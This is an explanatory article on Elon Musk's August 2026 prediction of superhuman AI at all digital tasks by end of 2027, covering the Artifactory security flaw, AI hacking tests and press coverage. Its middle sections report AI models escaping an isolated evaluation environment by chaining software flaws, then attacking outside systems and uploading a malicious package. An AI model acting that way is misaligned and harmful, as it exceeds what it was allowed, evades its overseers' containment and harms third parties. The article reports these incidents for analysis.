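# Elon Musk's August 2026 prediction of superhuman AI at all digital tasks by the end of 2027

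## The exchange on X on 30 and 31 August 2026

On 31 August 2026 Elon Musk predicted on the social network X that artificial intelligence (AI) "will be able to do anything digital" and do it "at a superhuman level by the end of next year", meaning the end of 2027. In brackets, he excluded anything that requires "shaping atoms". Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which also develops AI. He was replying to Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the software company Vercel, in a conversation that had started with a security flaw in a tool for software developers.

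The only other text in the post is Rauch's user name, which marks it as a reply. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post with its time stamp. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has disputed the AI industry's forecasts for years, doubted Musk's too.

Musk had used similar wording about atoms before. Molla reports in *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI* that Musk had earlier written that Tesla would probably be the first to put artificial general intelligence (AGI) into "humanoid/atom-shaping form", meaning its Optimus robots. AGI has no agreed definition, but Musk tends to use it for technology smarter than the smartest human. The bracket therefore excludes robots and manual work from the prediction, which still covers everything that happens on a computer.

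### AI models and AI agents

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from hand-written rules. Training starts with a formula containing billions of adjustable numbers. Computers run examples, mostly text, pictures and program code, through the formula, measure how far each output is from the desired one, and adjust the numbers slightly to shrink the gap. After many rounds, the formula can continue a text, answer a question or write a working program. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Musk's Grok all run on such models.

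A model by itself only takes an input and returns an output. An AI agent is a model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out many steps with little human help. The model writes an instruction, for instance to open a certain file, and ordinary software executes it and returns the result. The model uses that result to choose its next step, and the loop continues until the model reports that the job is done or reaches a limit on time or money. In spring 2026, Axios reported that Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet released, let agents work on their own to break into corporate and government systems.

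Musk wrote only "AI", but his sentence makes little sense without agents. Preparing a company's accounts, for example, takes hours of linked steps across several programs, and a model can't do that with a single answer, however good.

### Musk, Rauch and their companies

Musk helped to found OpenAI before Grok existed, and in April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to CNBC's account, carried in Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*, he said he had wanted a nonprofit counterweight to Google and that the idea came to him after an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. The two had once been close, but *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023) reports that Page stopped seeing Musk after Musk hired away one of Google's top people. Page also comes up in the thread with Rauch.

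Musk's later AI company, xAI, makes the Grok models. SpaceX had bought it by early February 2026, when Hard Fork's podcast episode *Elon Musk’s Mega-Merger + We Test Google’s Project Genie* (2026) discussed the purchase as a move ahead of a planned stock market listing. SpaceX had filed for that listing by mid-May, according to a photo caption in Rogelberg's *‘Maybe me too’* (2026). By July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was taunting Musk on X about what he was selling to "public market investors". Daring Fireball's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk Argue Over Who’s Running the Bigger Scam* (2026) reproduces the quarrel. When Musk wrote to Rauch at the end of August, he headed a public company with a large AI division, and its shareholders could read his post.

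Musk's company SpaceX had also just bought Cursor, whose code editor has AI models write and change programs on request, for $60 billion. SpaceX announced a partnership with Cursor in April that included an option to buy the company, said in June that it would buy, and closed the deal around 15 August. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) gives these dates and summarises a report in The Information, a technology news site, about Musk's first address to Cursor's staff in August. Five unnamed insiders told the site that Musk had admitted xAI had "fallen behind" and had described Cursor as his way of catching up.

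Others had reached the same conclusion about xAI months earlier. In March, according to Teslarati, the forecaster Peter Wildeford placed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a virtual tie for the lead, with xAI about seven months behind. Musk wrote that month that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. Pearl cites a Bloomberg report that xAI's own staff often used Claude to write code.

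Musk's financial interest is a reason for caution about the prediction, since a forecast that AI will soon do all digital work makes a company that has just paid $60 billion for an AI coding business look more valuable. But he seems to have spoken in much the same way in private. Insiders at the Cursor meeting recalled him telling staff that AI models were sure to become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did. Although the speech was meant to rouse new employees, it suggests that he believes something close to what he posted. In July he had also publicly proposed that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and that they review each other's most advanced models before release, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from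 rival labs*.

Rauch, who is less of a public figure than Musk, runs Vercel, a company that hosts websites and maintains Next.js, a widely used toolkit for building them. Vercel also sells an AI tool that turns written requests into working web pages. Both men earn part of their income from AI that writes software, and neither had a commercial reason to play down what it can do.

### Dating the posts from their numbers

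The web address of every post on X contains a long number that encodes the time of posting. The upper part of the number is a count of milliseconds since a fixed moment on 4 November 2010, and the lowest 22 binary digits distinguish posts from the same millisecond. Removing those 22 digits (shifting the number right by 22 bits) leaves the count. Adding 1,288,834,974,657, which is the starting moment in milliseconds since the beginning of 1970, the usual zero point for computer clocks, then gives the time of posting.

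Removing 22 binary digits is the same as dividing by 2 to the power of 22, or 4,194,304, and throwing away the remainder. For the prediction the sum runs as follows:

- 2,094,242,307,511,853,196 ÷ 4,194,304 = 499,306,275,251, without the remainder
- 499,306,275,251 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,788,141,249,908 milliseconds since the start of 1970
- 1,788,141,249.908 seconds = 20,696 whole days and 6,849.908 seconds

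Musk's post came 20,696 days, 1 hour, 54 minutes and just under 10 seconds after the start of 1 January 1970, so he made the prediction at 01:54 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 31 August 2026. It was then 21:54 on Sunday 30 August in New York and 18:54 in California, which is why the post can be dated to either day. The deadline is the same either way, because "next year" means 2027 on both dates.

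The result agrees with the stamp in Marcus's copy, 1:54 AM on 31 August. His essay also shows three posts by other people, each with its number and its time, and the same arithmetic gives the right minute for all three. Applied to the whole thread, it yields this order:

| Post | Number | Time (UTC) | Time in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauch on the Artifactory flaw | 2094122005193003077 | 30 August, 17:56:07 | 30 August, 13:56:07 |
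| Musk on Larry Page and hacking | 2094241314292347316 | 31 August, 01:50:13 | 30 August, 21:50:13 |
| Rauch on the objections people still raise | 2094241877990178966 | 31 August, 01:52:27 | 30 August, 21:52:27 |
| Musk's prediction | 2094242307511853196 | 31 August, 01:54:09 | 30 August, 21:54:09 |

### The thread in order

Rauch began by warning about a critical flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that developers use to store and distribute software components. Intruder's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026), a page that tracks the flaw, reproduces the opening of his post but cuts off mid-sentence. The opening describes how severe the flaw is and how little an attacker needs to exploit it, and doesn't mention AI. Readers who followed security news would have connected the post to AI anyway because, as The Stack reported, OpenAI's agents had recently found a different critical flaw in Artifactory and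 used it to escape the closed environment they were running in.

Musk joined in nearly eight hours later. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) only paraphrases his first reply, in which he recalled a past remark by Page about AI's aptitude for hacking. The article does not quote or date Page's remark, so it is unclear whether Page meant it as a warning or as praise. The article also does not identify the post Musk was answering, but it was probably the warning about Artifactory, because Rauch's second post had not yet appeared.

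Two minutes and fourteen seconds later Rauch wrote that people are running out of "but it can't do this one other thing". He was describing a familiar pattern in arguments about AI, in which a system masters something doubters thought it couldn't do, the doubters point to something else it still cannot do, and a later system does that too. His post moved the conversation from hacking to what AI can do in general.

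Musk's prediction came one minute and forty-two seconds later. It goes much further than what Rauch had said, although it sounds like plain agreement. Rauch claimed that the list of exceptions is getting shorter, which could continue for a very long time without the list ever running out. Musk claimed that no exceptions will remain for digital work, and he gave a date. Nothing earlier in the thread supports that step. The discussion had been about breaking into computer systems, where an attacker finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked and an AI agent can easily try many times. Much digital work offers no such signal. For example, a legal brief or a film script can look finished and still be poor, and it may take an expert to notice.

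It is hard to say how much the speed of Musk's reply matters. He answered within two minutes of the post, so he probably did not consider whether "anything" held for every profession. But he had been giving dates for AI for years and may have been repeating a settled opinion. The haste is a reason not to rely too much on his exact wording, though it has little bearing on whether his opinion is right.

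### What the prediction leaves out

Musk did not define "superhuman". It could mean better than an average office worker or better than the best living specialist, and AI could reach those two levels years apart. He proposed no test and named no one to judge the outcome. He also did not say whether a single system must outperform people at every task or whether different systems could do so at different tasks.

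Musk's post gave a date and a level of performance but no evidence for either. He also gave no probability, and wrote that AI "will" be able to do these things. In an April 2024 forecast that Marcus quotes, by contrast, Musk called his date a "guess", used the word "probably", and gave a reason: the amount of computing hardware devoted to AI was growing about tenfold every nine months or so. Replies on X are usually short, and he may well have had reasons in August 2026 that he did not write down.

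Musk also named no company in the sentence and promised nothing about Grok. His prediction would still come true if such an AI came first from one of the laboratories that he told Cursor's staff he was chasing.

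## The Artifactory flaw and AI agents as hackers

The flaw that started the thread, CVE-2026-82329, let attackers take control of Artifactory servers without a password. The number identifies it in the CVE catalogue, a public list of known software flaws. Musk's prediction grew out of a conversation about hacking, so the flaw is somewhat relevant to judging his reasons. It is poor evidence about AI, though, because no source shows that AI found it or took part in the attacks that followed. Other break-ins and tests from 2026 are much better evidence of what AI agents can do as hackers.

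### What Artifactory stores

Developers assemble most programs from existing components. A team writing a payment app, for instance, adds its own code to ready-made components for encryption, reading dates and connecting to a database. Artifactory stores both the components and the finished programs. A build server fetches the components from Artifactory, combines them with the team's code and uploads the finished program. The machines that run the program then download it from Artifactory. Most of this happens automatically, often many times a day.

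An administrator of the store can replace those files, create accounts and access stored passwords and keys. If an intruder with these rights swaps the date component for a doctored copy, that copy will end up in the next build of the payment app and of every other program that uses the component. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told SC Media that finished programs are exposed too, because other systems already trust them and fetch them automatically.

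Digital signatures limit the damage. If developers sign each file with a secret key that they keep outside Artifactory, any machine that checks the signature will reject a swapped file. Noelle Murata of the security firm Xcape recommended this in the same article. The build server also has to check signatures, or it will produce a properly signed program that contains the swapped file.

### From the advisory to the attacks

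JFrog announced the flaw and released fixes on 28 August 2026. MITRE's *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026), the flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue, describes a potential authentication bypass, a flaw that lets someone in without valid credentials. An attacker who could reach the server over a network, but had no account on it, might obtain administrator rights "under default configuration", the settings Artifactory has when first installed.

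JFrog had already repaired its own cloud service. Customers who ran Artifactory on their own servers had to install one of six fixed versions, depending on which release they used. Versions JFrog had released three days earlier to fix other flaws still contained this one, so customers who had updated that week had to update again.

Fastly, which carries and filters web traffic for other companies, counted how many attempts to exploit the flaw crossed its network (*JFrog Artifactory Authentication Bypass Exploitation Activity*, 2026).

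| Date | Attempts | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | none | JFrog announced the flaw |
| 29 and 30 August | fewer than ten a day | Rauch posted his warning on the 30th |
| 31 August | about 75,000 | Security firms and researchers, testing for the flaw, made about 73,000 of these |
| 1 September | just over 171,000 | Someone published a working exploit |
| 2 September | about 406,000 | The US government listed the flaw as exploited |

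These are attempts, not break-ins. Much of the traffic came from rented machines that each tried thousands of addresses without first checking whether Artifactory was running there. The Stack noted that well-run organisations mostly keep Artifactory off the public internet, and that the number exposing it was not immediately known. The mass attacks had not yet begun when Rauch and Musk were writing.

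On 1 September, the security firm watchTowr reported that attackers had broken into its decoy servers, which record what intruders do, and were giving themselves administrator credentials and listing users and groups. *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026) covered the report the same day. On 2 September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. Federal agencies had until 5 September to install the fix, according to the vulnerability tracker OffSeq. Three days is very short for a system that a whole organisation's software depends on, and the fix alone was not enough because it did not cancel credentials that an intruder had already created.

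CISA listed two more Artifactory flaws on 11 September, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026) describes attackers who combined two flaws to take administrator control of unpatched servers and install backdoors. They exploited a third flaw separately. Fixes for all three had been available for weeks, but customers were slow to install them, according to the security company Wiz, cited in Smith's *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches* (2026).

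### How the flaw scored 9.8

Rauch's post had drawn nearly 345,000 views by the time Intruder copied its opening. He called 9.8 "a disastrous vulnerability score" and compared it to a magnitude 9.8 earthquake. He wrote that the flaw affected default settings and that an attacker needed no login and no action by a user, which matches JFrog's description. But he also labeled the flaw RCE, or remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run their own programs on the server. JFrog's description mentions only administrator rights.

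The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The scorer answers eight multiple-choice questions about the flaw, and a fixed formula converts the answers into a number. JFrog's answers are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The weights below are from CVSS version 3.1.

| Question | JFrog's answer | Weight |
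|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker strike from? | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What rights does the attacker need beforehand? | None | 0.85 |
| Does a user have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much confidential data can leak? | High | 0.56 |
| How much can the attacker alter? | High | 0.56 |
| How much can the attacker put out of service? | High | 0.56 |
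| Does the damage count as spreading beyond the product? | No | Selects the formula |

The three kinds of damage go into an impact score and the first four answers into an exploitability score:

- Combined damage: 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 1 − 0.0852 = 0.9148
- Impact: 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.87
- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
- Total: 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which the rules round up to the next tenth, 9.8

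Intruder lists the same two parts as 5.9 and 3.9. The first seven answers are the worst available, so 9.8 is the highest possible score for a flaw whose damage doesn't count as spreading beyond the product. If JFrog had answered yes to the last question, whether the damage spreads in that way, a different formula would have given about 10.7, which the rules cap at 10. Because JFrog answered no, the score covers harm to Artifactory itself but leaves out harm to the programs built from its files, the harm that the specialists in SC Media's article feared most.

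Rauch's comparison with an earthquake conveys how serious the flaw was, but the two scales work differently. Earthquake magnitude is logarithmic, so one whole step up means about 32 times as much energy. It has no fixed top, although the length of the Earth's faults limits it in practice. The strongest earthquake recorded by instruments, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5, and a 9.8 would release almost three times as much energy. CVSS scores stop at 10, and a one-point difference has no such physical meaning. If an attacker on Artifactory had first needed an ordinary user account, exploitability would have fallen to 2.84 and the score to 8.8. The flaw would then have been less dangerous, but the scores don't measure how many times less.

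Thousands of entries in the CVE catalogue score 9.8, a magnitude no recorded earthquake has reached. A CVSS score doesn't measure how likely an attack is, so specialists use a separate statistical estimate for that. OffSeq put it at 14.3% for this flaw in the 30 days after 26 November, higher than for 97% of catalogued flaws.

### Whether AI had any part in it

JFrog credited nobody with finding CVE-2026-82329, and the catalogue entry does not name a finder. The Stack did not find the flaw in OpenAI's technical account of its Artifactory findings and concluded that it was unclear how the flaw had been discovered. An AI model may have found it, or a person who examined Artifactory more closely after the summer's news about it, but no published evidence supports either possibility.

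The same goes for the attacks. Fastly ties the surge to the publication of a working exploit, calls the pattern standard, and does not mention AI. Attackers have used ordinary scanning programs for such attacks for decades. SOC Prime, a security company, wrote that nobody had traced the early attacks to a known group. Some of the attackers may well have used AI to write their tools, and counts of network traffic would hardly reveal it.

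AI did find flaws in Artifactory in July 2026, an episode easily confused with the August flaw. On 27 July JFrog (2026) published a post about its work with OpenAI on "zero-day" flaws, which a product's maker does not know about and so has had no time to fix. Braincap, a small technology blog, says that OpenAI's models discovered the flaws, eight in all, during a security evaluation and combined them to get out of an isolated environment and onto the internet. The Stack identifies one, CVE-2026-66384, as the critical flaw the agents used. JFrog fixed the eight in version 7.161.15 and the August flaw a month later, in version 7.161.20. McKay (2026) recounts in *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* that, after breaking out, OpenAI's AI also attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

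The July episode is much better evidence of skill than exploiting a single flaw with a score of 9.8 would have been. The Dutch cyber security centre's *Advisory NCSC-2026-0272* (2026), which covers the July flaws and links to OpenAI's page on the incident, lists eleven with scores between 6.5 and 8.8. Flaws of that kind often give an attacker only part of what they need. Combining several takes planning, because the attacker has to see that the result of one step makes another possible. If Braincap's account is right, the models combined flaws that no one had described before.

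Musk's remark about AI and hacking therefore fits the July episode far better than it fits the flaw Rauch was warning about.

### The UK test of December 2026

Three months after the prediction, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the hardest of the institute's simulated company networks. Its designers secured it as a careful company would and did not deliberately leave a way in.

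That second feature makes the test unusually demanding. In most hacking exercises, the designer deliberately leaves a route, such as an old flaw or a password in a forgotten file, so the player knows that a solution exists. On Zero Energy, the models had to find weaknesses that the designers had not planted, and the institute says that both did original security research. Both of these OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, well below a day's pay for a security specialist in the United States.

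The institute also reported three conditions that made the task easier or less realistic, and they matter to different degrees for Musk's claim:

- The models ran with their safeguards off. Without this they might have refused to attack at all. It matters a great deal for the question of who could misuse the public versions, but hardly at all for Musk's claim, which is about ability.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. Part of the success may be due to that, and a repeat without the error would be worth more than the original result.
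- Nobody was defending the network. In a real company, staff or monitoring software may notice an intruder and shut them out, so a human attacker has to work quietly and can't try everything. The test measured whether the models could break in, and left open whether they could do so unnoticed.

Even with these reservations, progress has been fast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded on Zero Energy, but by 1 December two models were succeeding every time. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models as "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety rules.

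The test does not show that the models are superhuman, because it did not compare them with the best human intruders attacking the same network with the same starting access. Those people might also get in, though it would almost certainly cost more than $168. The result does make it plausible that AI will surpass the best people at this job before the end of 2027, if it has not already.

### AI in real attacks

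Models have broken into real systems as well as simulated ones. ABC News' *A concern to all* (2026) reports that by 11 August OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed hacks that their models carried out on their own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had told Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into outside systems. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software store. These incidents partly counter the objection that tests are artificial, but they are weaker evidence about the limits of the models' skill, since real systems are often poorly protected.

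AI companies were meanwhile warning that attacks would get worse. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in mid-August that organisations would have to improve their security "with unprecedented speed", as McKay reports. On 27 August, three days before Rauch's post, more than 100 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, forecast in a joint letter that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. *Google, OpenAI and Over 100 Companies Call for More Action* (Gil, 2026) points out that the letter's main remedy was more AI, which several signatories sell.

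The first half of that forecast came true quickly. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with illegally resold access to better models. The centre's findings support the second half less clearly. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

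This is weaker evidence against Musk's prediction than it looks, even though a superhuman hacker ought to come up with something new. Attackers want to get in with the least effort, and the September attacks on Artifactory show that old flaws are enough when customers leave servers unpatched for weeks. Most criminals also lacked the best tools. McKay notes that in August, OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Mythos were still closed programmes for vetted partners. The centre observed what ordinary attackers do with cheap models. Musk's claim is about the strongest models, so the AI Security Institute's test, which measured what those models can do without restrictions, is more relevant.

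### How far hacking supports the prediction

Hacking is difficult, well-paid and entirely digital work. Two years ago, many people would have said AI could not do it alone. The speed of that change supports Musk's prediction. But hacking suits AI agents unusually well, so it is hard to generalise from it to all other digital work.

One reason is that an attacker usually needs to succeed only once. If an agent has a 1% chance of getting into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting in at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. In accounting, one mistake can make the whole result wrong. If a set of accounts takes 100 steps and every step has to be right, an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time will produce correct accounts with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real attempts are not independent, and accountants check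 and correct their work, but the two jobs still differ in this way.

Zero Energy complicates this argument. Taking over a hardened network is itself a long chain of steps, and models that succeed in every completed run must have noticed when a step failed and tried something else, rather than relied on one lucky attempt. That ability should carry over to other long computer tasks, but less well to those where a failed step is hard to notice, such as legal drafting.

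Defending a network is also a digital task, so Musk's "anything" covers it. Some of this work suits AI for the same reasons that attacking does, since the OpenAI models that broke Artifactory in July also gave JFrog a list of flaws to fix. But the September attacks succeeded where customers had not installed available fixes. Updating a server that hundreds of programs depend on means working out what might break, agreeing on a time with the affected teams, and deciding how much risk to accept in the meantime. Much of this work is done through a computer, so for Musk to be right, AI would have to do it better than people by the end of 2027. A test of breaking into systems does not measure how well AI does this work.

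## How the press reported the prediction

Few news organisations covered Musk's post, so most people who saw the prediction probably saw it on X. The reports that did appear changed his wording in small ways that make the claim easier or harder to fulfil. Many more reports covered a similar forecast that he gave by video on 1 September to ministers from the G20 group of large economies, and the two are easy to confuse.

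### The post's reach

Within about two hours, Rauch's last post and Musk's prediction had roughly 184,000 views combined. When Marcus reproduced the prediction in early September, it alone had 1.54 million views, 9,120 likes, 901 reposts and 553 replies.

The post's 1.54 million views may represent far fewer readers, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen and can count the same person several times. About one view in 170 led to a like, and liking the post doesn't show that someone believed the forecast.

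### Reports of the post itself

The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal last updated its story at 13:19 Indian time on 31 August, less than six hours after Musk posted. It listed nine fields that Musk had supposedly named, including law, accounting, customer support and scientific modelling, but he named none of them in his post. The newspaper took the list from a summary circulating on X and said so in the body of the article, but the paragraph under the headline attributes several of the fields directly to Musk. The list doesn't widen his claim, because "anything digital" already covers law and accounting, but it gives readers the impression that he had considered those fields in particular. Nothing in the thread suggests that he had.

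The headline says, in quotation marks, that AI "will do" anything digital. This is a stronger claim than Musk's post, which says AI "will be able to do" it, because companies may take years to use an ability once it exists. The article makes a weaker claim than the post. It says AI will "match or exceed" people in "nearly every category" of digital work, which would be true even if AI only equalled people and fell short in a few categories.

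The newspaper mentioned Page's remark about hacking but left out the Artifactory flaw, so readers could not tell why hacking had come up. It did link to both of Musk's posts, and anyone who followed the links could see that the prediction contains no list of professions. Digg, a site that summarises popular posts, treated two of the thread's four posts as the whole exchange.

The prediction reached Vietnam nine days later, on 9 September, when GenK published *Elon Musk dự đoán trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). The article is based on the post rather than the G20 talk, since it says Musk made the forecast on his own social network and it keeps the phrase about shaping atoms, which it correctly explains as meaning work done entirely inside a computer. GenK added its own examples, including data processing and checking software for flaws, and its own assurance that machines will work faster, more accurately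 and more tirelessly than people. In the introduction, GenK asks whether the end of intellectual labour is near. Đức Khương's *Elon Musk dự đoán trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), on the business site CafeBiz, is the same text, posted fourteen minutes later.

Searches found no report of the post by a large international outlet. A short item may exist, but the major newsrooms evidently did not treat the post as important news, perhaps because Musk often makes such forecasts. The G20 meeting also gave journalists a better occasion to write about him.

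### Reports of the G20 talk

The news agencies that covered the meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, left out the forecast about digital work. Rozen and Whittington, writing for Reuters, reported Musk's criticism of European regulation and his call for new sources of energy. The AFP story in the Jamaica Observer (2026) focused on electricity for data centres and included Musk's estimate of what AI would do for the world economy. The agencies' choice was reasonable because the ministers had come to discuss rules and infrastructure.

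The forecast spread mainly through outlets that relied on other people's reports. One was the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (快科技). *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作 人类将无法与AI竞争软件开发* (2 September 2026) cites unnamed media reports in its first sentence and never mentions the post on X. Sina, a large Chinese portal, published the same text eight minutes after another portal, ifeng.

Kuai Keji put Musk's talk in the wrong city, Asheville, some 300 kilometres to the west. G20 finance officials had met there but finished on Monday 31 August, the day before Musk spoke, according to ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial talks spotlight AI, data centers* (2026). In 自由時報's *馬斯克拋震撼彈！AI帶動全球經濟飆升30％ 人形機器人10年衝上10億台* (2026), Taiwan's Liberty Times made the bigger mistake of saying that Musk addressed the finance ministers and central bankers themselves. The Chinese company NetEase repeated this in 网易科技's *马斯克：AI或令全球经济增长20%-30%，未来十年人形机器人将达10亿台*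 (2026). The Malaysian news agency also said he spoke to finance ministers in Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026), which relays a Russian agency's report. ABC11, a local television station, had published the correct venue nearly three hours before the Liberty Times story appeared.

This shared mistake shows how little the writers checked. People who had watched the talk would be unlikely to all place it in Asheville, so the Chinese-language reports with this error probably derive from one faulty account. A dozen headlines about the forecast may therefore come from only two or three independent reports.

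Other outlets got the venue right, or at least avoided the error:

- 环球市场播报's *科技巨头的G20* (2026), on a Chinese financial site, names the hotel and both hosts.
- The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy*, from Hong Kong, correctly calls the event an innovation summit.
- InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026), from Ukraine, links to a recording of the talk.
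- 東森美洲電視's *馬斯克G20大談AI 估全球經濟成長30% 人形機器人10年上看10億台* comes from a Chinese-language broadcaster in the United States and says only that Musk spoke at a G20 summit.
- DoNews' *马斯克预测十年内人形机器人将超10亿台*, a Chinese news brief, places the talk in Chapel Hill and carries a notice that an AI model generated the text.

They nevertheless disagree about what he forecast. The table sets their versions beside the post and the two reports that rest on it.

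| Source | How much AI will be able to do | How well | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's post | Anything digital | At a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| Free Press Journal | Nearly every category of digital work | Matching or exceeding people | End of 2027 |
| GenK | Every digital task | Better than people | End of 2027 |
| 快科技 (Kuai Keji) | All digital work, replacing people in digital jobs | Independently | End of 2027 |
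| 环球市场播报 | All digital work | Not given | End of 2027 |
| The Standard | Nearly all digital tasks | At "Stockfish level" | End of 2027 |
| 東森美洲電視 | A large amount of non-physical work | Not given | End of 2027 |
| InternetUA | Practically any non-physical task | Not given | In 12 to 18 months |
| DoNews | Various digital tasks | Efficiently | 2027 at the earliest |

The most serious omission in most of the G20 reports is the word "superhuman" or any equivalent. They describe AI as completing the work, which is a much lower bar, since a program can complete a tax return without doing it better than a good accountant. Musk may have left the word out of his talk, in which case the reports are accurate, but anyone who read only those reports would come away with a weaker claim than the one he posted.

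Kuai Keji's version errs in the other direction, by confusing whether AI can do a job with whether employers will give it the job. Musk's post is only about what AI will be able to do, so his prediction could come true even if every accountant is still employed at the end of 2027.

Musk compared AI to Stockfish, a chess program that easily beats even the best human players. Kuai Keji and InternetUA both apply the comparison to programming, while The Standard extends it to nearly all digital tasks. That would be a far stronger claim, since a lawyer would then have as little chance against AI as a grandmaster has against Stockfish.

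The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA seems to have merged two predictions. In Kuai Keji's account, Musk expected AI to make a leap in engineering and other digital fields within 12 to 18 months, and gave the end of 2027 as the date for all digital work. InternetUA applies the 12 to 18 months to all digital work. Eighteen months from the talk is 1 March 2028, two months after Musk's deadline.

### Marcus's complaint

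Marcus published his essay on 2 September, the day most of these reports appeared. He complains that journalists usually repeat Musk's forecasts without questioning them, as they did for a decade with his dates for driverless cars. He calls this kind of reporting "CEO said a thing". He wants reporters to check how a forecaster's earlier dates turned out and ask what the forecaster gains from new ones, which he says political reporters do all the time.

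His main example is an item from The Information that he had received by email that morning. He grants that it explained why Musk wants to build robots, but objects that it contained no evaluation of the forecasts. The item is a weak example of how the press covered the prediction about digital work, because it apparently dealt with what Musk had told the G20 about robots and the economy. The Information also doesn't generally take Musk at his word, as its August report on his speech to Cursor's staff shows.

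Marcus names two exceptions. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, challenged Musk in an interview, and Ronan Farrow challenged Sam Altman in The New Yorker. Marcus considers such cases "all too rare".

The press mostly relayed the forecast with little scrutiny. Kuai Keji and The Standard repeat several very large figures, including a billion humanoid robots within ten years, and mention none of Musk's earlier forecasts. 网易科技 opens by saying that Musk rarely shies away from bold predictions, which a reader could take as a warning or a compliment. 环球市场播报 cautions that these were Musk's own statements and that no government had endorsed them, but a government's endorsement would not make the forecast more likely to come true.

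The Free Press Journal covered the prediction better than most outlets. It reported that Musk had made aggressive predictions about AI before, and that this one was his own assessment rather than a benchmarked or peer-reviewed forecast. It also noted that nobody had independently verified the claim, which was not yet possible because the claim was about the end of 2027. A reporter could have checked Musk's older forecasts, but the newspaper did not say how any of them had turned out.

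Some larger outlets were less deferential than Marcus suggests. In an article from around June, Fortune introduced Musk as "known for his rosy predictions". In late August, Landymore (2026) attacked Musk's reason for wanting to build powerful AI before others do in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*. The technology site Gizmodo ridiculed the G20 appearance in *Elon Musk’s Evil Floating Head Era Has Begun*, but it mocked the looming face on the screen, which doesn't help readers judge whether a forecast is sound. Marcus gives examples but no count to support his claim that the media "very rarely" challenge Musk. The large outlets' silence about the post may even count slightly against his claim, because an editor who ignores a forecast may have judged it not worth repeating.

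He wrote that readers could come back "in two years (or two weeks)" for nearly identical predictions. Three weeks later, on 23 September, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) and *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reported that Musk now expected AI to surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027 or in 2028. Mehta's article, again in the Free Press Journal, this time included an objection from experts that AI's growing role in research doesn't necessarily mean complete mastery of every discipline.

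### The case for simply reporting what Musk says

The kind of article Marcus dislikes has a reasonable defense. Musk's statements about AI are news whether or not he is right, because he runs a public company that sells AI and was the first invited speaker at a meeting of G20 ministers. Shareholders and voters have an interest in knowing what he tells people in power. A technology reporter with an hour to write is also poorly equipped to judge a question that divides specialists, and a hasty dismissal could turn out as wrong as the forecast.

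Plain reports also create the record that critics need later. Marcus's strongest evidence against Musk is an April 2024 forecast, which he can quote at length because someone preserved the wording.

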